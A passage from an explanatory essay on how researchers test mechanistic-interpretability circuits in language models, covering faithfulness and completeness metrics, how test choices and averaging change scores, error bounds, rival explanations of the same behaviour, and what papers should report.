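- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts, so that the circuit and the model also react alike to damage.
- Minimality: for every part v there should be a set K of other parts for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large, so that every part matters in at least one situation.

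Suppose heads A and B can each carry Mary's name to the end of the sentence. The logit difference is 3.5 if at least one of them does so and 0 if neither does. Head Z does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst completeness gap | Minimality score of the least useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A, B and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only head A is perfectly faithful but as incomplete as possible, because removing A leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still reaches 3.5 through B.

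Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit in GPT-2 small, without the backup heads and the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their full circuit. But when they removed whole groups of heads, the simpler circuit lost much more of its performance than the model did.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so nobody tests them all. Many researchers remove only the whole circuit. Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, use

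faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

completeness = [F(M without C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

where F(∅) is the value with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. The circuit with only head A scores 1 on both. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports the same kind of test on a reversed scale called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything.

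This shortcut can miss a backup. Suppose the model needs head A and at least one of heads B and X. The circuit of A and B then has a perfect faithfulness of 1. It also has a perfect completeness of 0, because X has no effect without A. But removing only B lowers the circuit's m to 0 and leaves the model's m at 3.5, because the model still has X. It is therefore worth removing groups of parts separately as well.

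Faithfulness can also exceed 1, for instance if a circuit omits the negative name movers. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48. This score isn't better than 1, because a circuit that strongly outperforms the model doesn't behave like the model.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models learn from examples in the prompt. On one kind of label, a circuit of 79 heads lost 0.28 of the model's margin of 0.55, while a random set of about the same size from the same layers lost 0.65, so size alone doesn't explain the result. When enlarged to 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model, but by the paper's own account, a circuit with that many heads is no longer sparse.

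### How the details of the test change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define a test of a circuit's faithfulness: the size of the units; whether to ablate parts, connections or whole paths; the replacement value; which tokens to intervene on; the direction of patching; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Seven well-known studies had each used a different combination.

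When the circuit for Mary and John was tested again, its score depended heavily on the method. The published score of 87 percent came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with average values at particular tokens. Replacing connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from other sentences instead of averages, or when the test ignored which token a head works at. The combination closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent, and other choices gave scores below zero.

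The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's m is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80 percent. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's m was close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

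Even in a model whose circuit is known, whether a connection belongs to the circuit can depend on how the test replaces its value. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from written algorithms. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so under that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but it is under a test that replaces the value with zero, which breaks the computation. Both answers are correct, because the two tests define different tasks. An earlier comparison had judged search methods that use values from other inputs against a circuit defined by zeros, and had found them imperfect. With matching definitions, all three methods recovered the circuit exactly.

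Without dismissing faithfulness scores as useless, Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide what the circuit is supposed to do, and to test connections if the circuit consists of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* later measured the effect of ignoring the advice about connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

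Other problems have persisted. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that the normalised score was unstable on broad question sets such as MMLU. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still averages separate ratios and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent.

The choice of cut-off can determine the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The ordinary model had the smaller circuit at 70 percent faithfulness, and the two tied at 85 percent. At 95 percent, the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections, while the other needed 2,000. Plotting faithfulness across all circuit sizes avoids having to pick an arbitrary cut-off.

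The choice of test sentences also affects the score. Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the giver's name came first (John, Mary, John) than when the recipient's did (Mary, John, John). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for four GPT-2 circuits with 5 percent of the connections, each found on a different variant of the task. Even the circuit found only on recipient-first sentences scored −0.12 on those and 0.20 on giver-first sentences. A score for a mixture of both orders therefore depends on their proportions.

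### Error bounds for a score

Scores also vary by chance, because researchers test only a sample of inputs and interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to put valid error bounds on the scores. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then estimates the average score over both, where each score is between 0 and 1.

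If the number of tests n is fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.030. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a good result. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. The bounds then hold whenever the researcher stops, but the margin after 2,000 tests grows to 0.070.

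A second method narrows the interval further when the scores vary little. It tests each candidate average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below the candidate. If the candidate is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rejects every candidate against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

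Asiaee applied both methods to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the task with Mary and John, restoring the heads' clean activations in corrupted runs. The circuits recovered 95.9 to 97.2 percent of the behaviour. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with the simple method and 0.005 with the betting method. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the largest circuit recovers at least 90 percent of the behaviour, and the simple method needed 1,875.

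The framework also lets a researcher test suspected failures more often, provided each of those results gets a correspondingly smaller weight. Someone who picks the best of 144 heads should divide δ by 144.

The bounds don't cover the choice of interventions. Asiaee shrank a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and swapped the values of the kept neurons between images. One shrunken version agreed with the original in 99.0 percent of tests when each neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

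The bounds also don't cover the choice of measure. Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, so two sentences with recoveries of −1 and 1 average 0.5 instead of 0. An incomplete explanation may also get a precise score. Three name movers alone recovered 96.4 percent, although they are only the last step of the mechanism. Asiaee points out that the method estimates a quantity reliably but can't show that the quantity identifies the mechanism.

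### Several explanations that pass the same test

More data wouldn't help us choose between incompatible explanations if they all had perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

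They began with circuits, and found that 85 of all the possible subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can have more than one interpretation. For example, suppose its value is the sum of the inputs, so it is 0 if neither is true, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count values of 1 and 2 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". Because such choices multiply from neuron to neuron, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

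Next they started with algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. The matches assigned gates to sets of existing neurons, so they didn't need the unrestricted alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network.

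As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

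These counts are high partly because the tests were lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone, so some of the 85 may contain useless parts or only half of a redundant mechanism. Tests of completeness and minimality would rule some of them out. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so rival algorithms have few chances to make different predictions. But these limitations don't as easily explain why two different algorithms both had a perfect IIA. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should show why.

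In language models, the evidence so far concerns circuits more than algorithms. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for rare and common words, but they were nearly interchangeable. Its tests could have detected a real difference, because the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function in a control experiment, where small transformers had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Finding that two circuits have different connections is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

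Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so the researchers make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The two models score 1 if the model's own variant is closer half the time, which means they are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

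They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method needs a circuit for each model, so any mistake in the circuit carries over to the result. It also requires a chosen level of description. Sun and Toneva found that without one, equivalence has absurd consequences.

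### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The wording of a claim should depend on the kind of experiment that supports it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's distinction between three strengths of causal claim and illustrates it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Strength | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
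|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if the activations had been different? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | What would happen with other requests |

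Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified activation, because one can change the activation, rerun the same request with the same random numbers for choosing words, and see what happens. But claims about concepts are hard to verify. Testing whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the harm" requires first deciding which change to the activations counts as recognising harm, and what should stay the same.

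Many papers make claims that are stronger than their evidence. Patching one set of heads may show that those heads are enough to change the answer, but calling them "the mechanism" also implies that no other set would be enough. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

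### Assumptions that papers leave out

An intervention supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate an otherwise unused pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. A high score doesn't show that these conditions hold.

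In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six papers discussed some assumptions and four stated none. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and only one person coded it. An extension to 30 papers, with two coders, again found no such section. But those coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a full paper has one. They also agreed in only 57 percent of cases on how much a paper disclosed.

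Some of the coding is debatable too. Wang and colleagues ran a greedy search that could have counted against their circuit for Mary and John, and it showed that the circuit was incomplete. Lin and Liu recorded no such test for that circuit.

The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want abstracts to make clear whether a claim is causal and how the evidence identifies the cause. The main text should number the assumptions, give a test for each or a result that would count against it, and explain what would change if the assumption were false.

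### Whether there is a right level of description

Stating the assumptions still leaves open which variables the explanation should contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think the network itself provides a standard. A network that handles new inputs well has learned regularities in its training data, and they regard its internal computation as an implicit explanation of its answers. They judge a researcher's explanation by how closely its intermediate values match the network's, layer by layer, and by how well it compresses the computation in a way people can understand.

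Checking intermediate values rules out many plausible explanations that checking answers alone doesn't. But in the XOR network, hundreds of interpretations of a circuit matched every neuron. Preferring the simplest one is a doubtful solution. Méloux and colleagues question why one extra node should count against an entirely different algorithm. Sun and Toneva's formal definition works only after someone has chosen a level of description. So far, formal criteria can compare explanations at a given level but haven't determined which level to use.

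*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that no formal criterion can ever determine which variables to use, because causal inference starts from variables that someone has already defined. For example, the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined until someone specifies how to change obesity, and the same is true of the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness without legal risk to the company" are different variables. A reader suggested that unsupervised learning might find variables objectively. The author replied that people would still choose the data, the algorithm and its assumptions, and would judge those choices by looking at the results.

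The essay proposes making the choice reproducible. Researchers should define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model label texts by that definition, check samples by hand, and publish the whole labelling procedure. Someone who disagrees could then inspect a hundred examples and propose a better definition.

This would make disputes about words such as "truthful" easier to settle, but agreement about labels shows only that people recognise a property in text, not that the model computes with it. The result also isn't a matter of taste just because people chose the variables. People devised both hypotheses about how Llama adds six months to August, but swapping activations between tasks favoured the plain sum. The essay allows for this, since it predicts that experiments will rule out a small part of the possible explanations.

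Pragmatic interpretability avoids the question of which level of description is right. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. By that standard, a probe that detects deception would be good enough, whether or not it reads the variable the model itself uses.

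Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that probes on sparse autoencoder features have failed on new kinds of data. A pragmatist can add the new data to the test, which helps with foreseen changes, but for unforeseen ones it helps to know why a method works. The account of repeated names in GPT-2 small, for instance, led to the prediction that a second mention of Mary would cause errors. Tests of usefulness also can't distinguish between explanations that work equally well, as the trained edits for truthfulness at random heads showed. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which heads normally matter, though not for someone who only wants truthful answers.

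### What to report

The table lists what readers need to judge a claim, with the circuit for Mary and John as the example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The kind of part, and whether the test keeps whole parts or only selected connections | Attention heads, each with a role in the sentence |
| Intervention | The replacement value, the direction of patching, the output measure and the order of averaging | Averages from sentences with three unrelated names; ratio of average logit differences |
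| Site | The layers, parts and tokens, and how the researchers chose them | For the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token, chosen by path patching |
| Input distribution | The source and number of inputs, the error bounds and the spread between inputs | 15 templates, with separate scores for each order of the names |
| Controls | Random parts of equal number, untrained networks or unrelated edits | A simpler circuit, which had a smaller faithfulness gap but was easier to prove incomplete |
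| Rivals excluded | Which other explanations predicted a different result, and which remain possible | Separate tests of name and position signals; other circuits remain possible |

This evidence fits the following claim: "On sentences from these 15 templates, the circuit keeps 87 percent of the average logit difference when we replace all other heads' outputs with averages. The circuit is incomplete, and other circuits may perform equally well."
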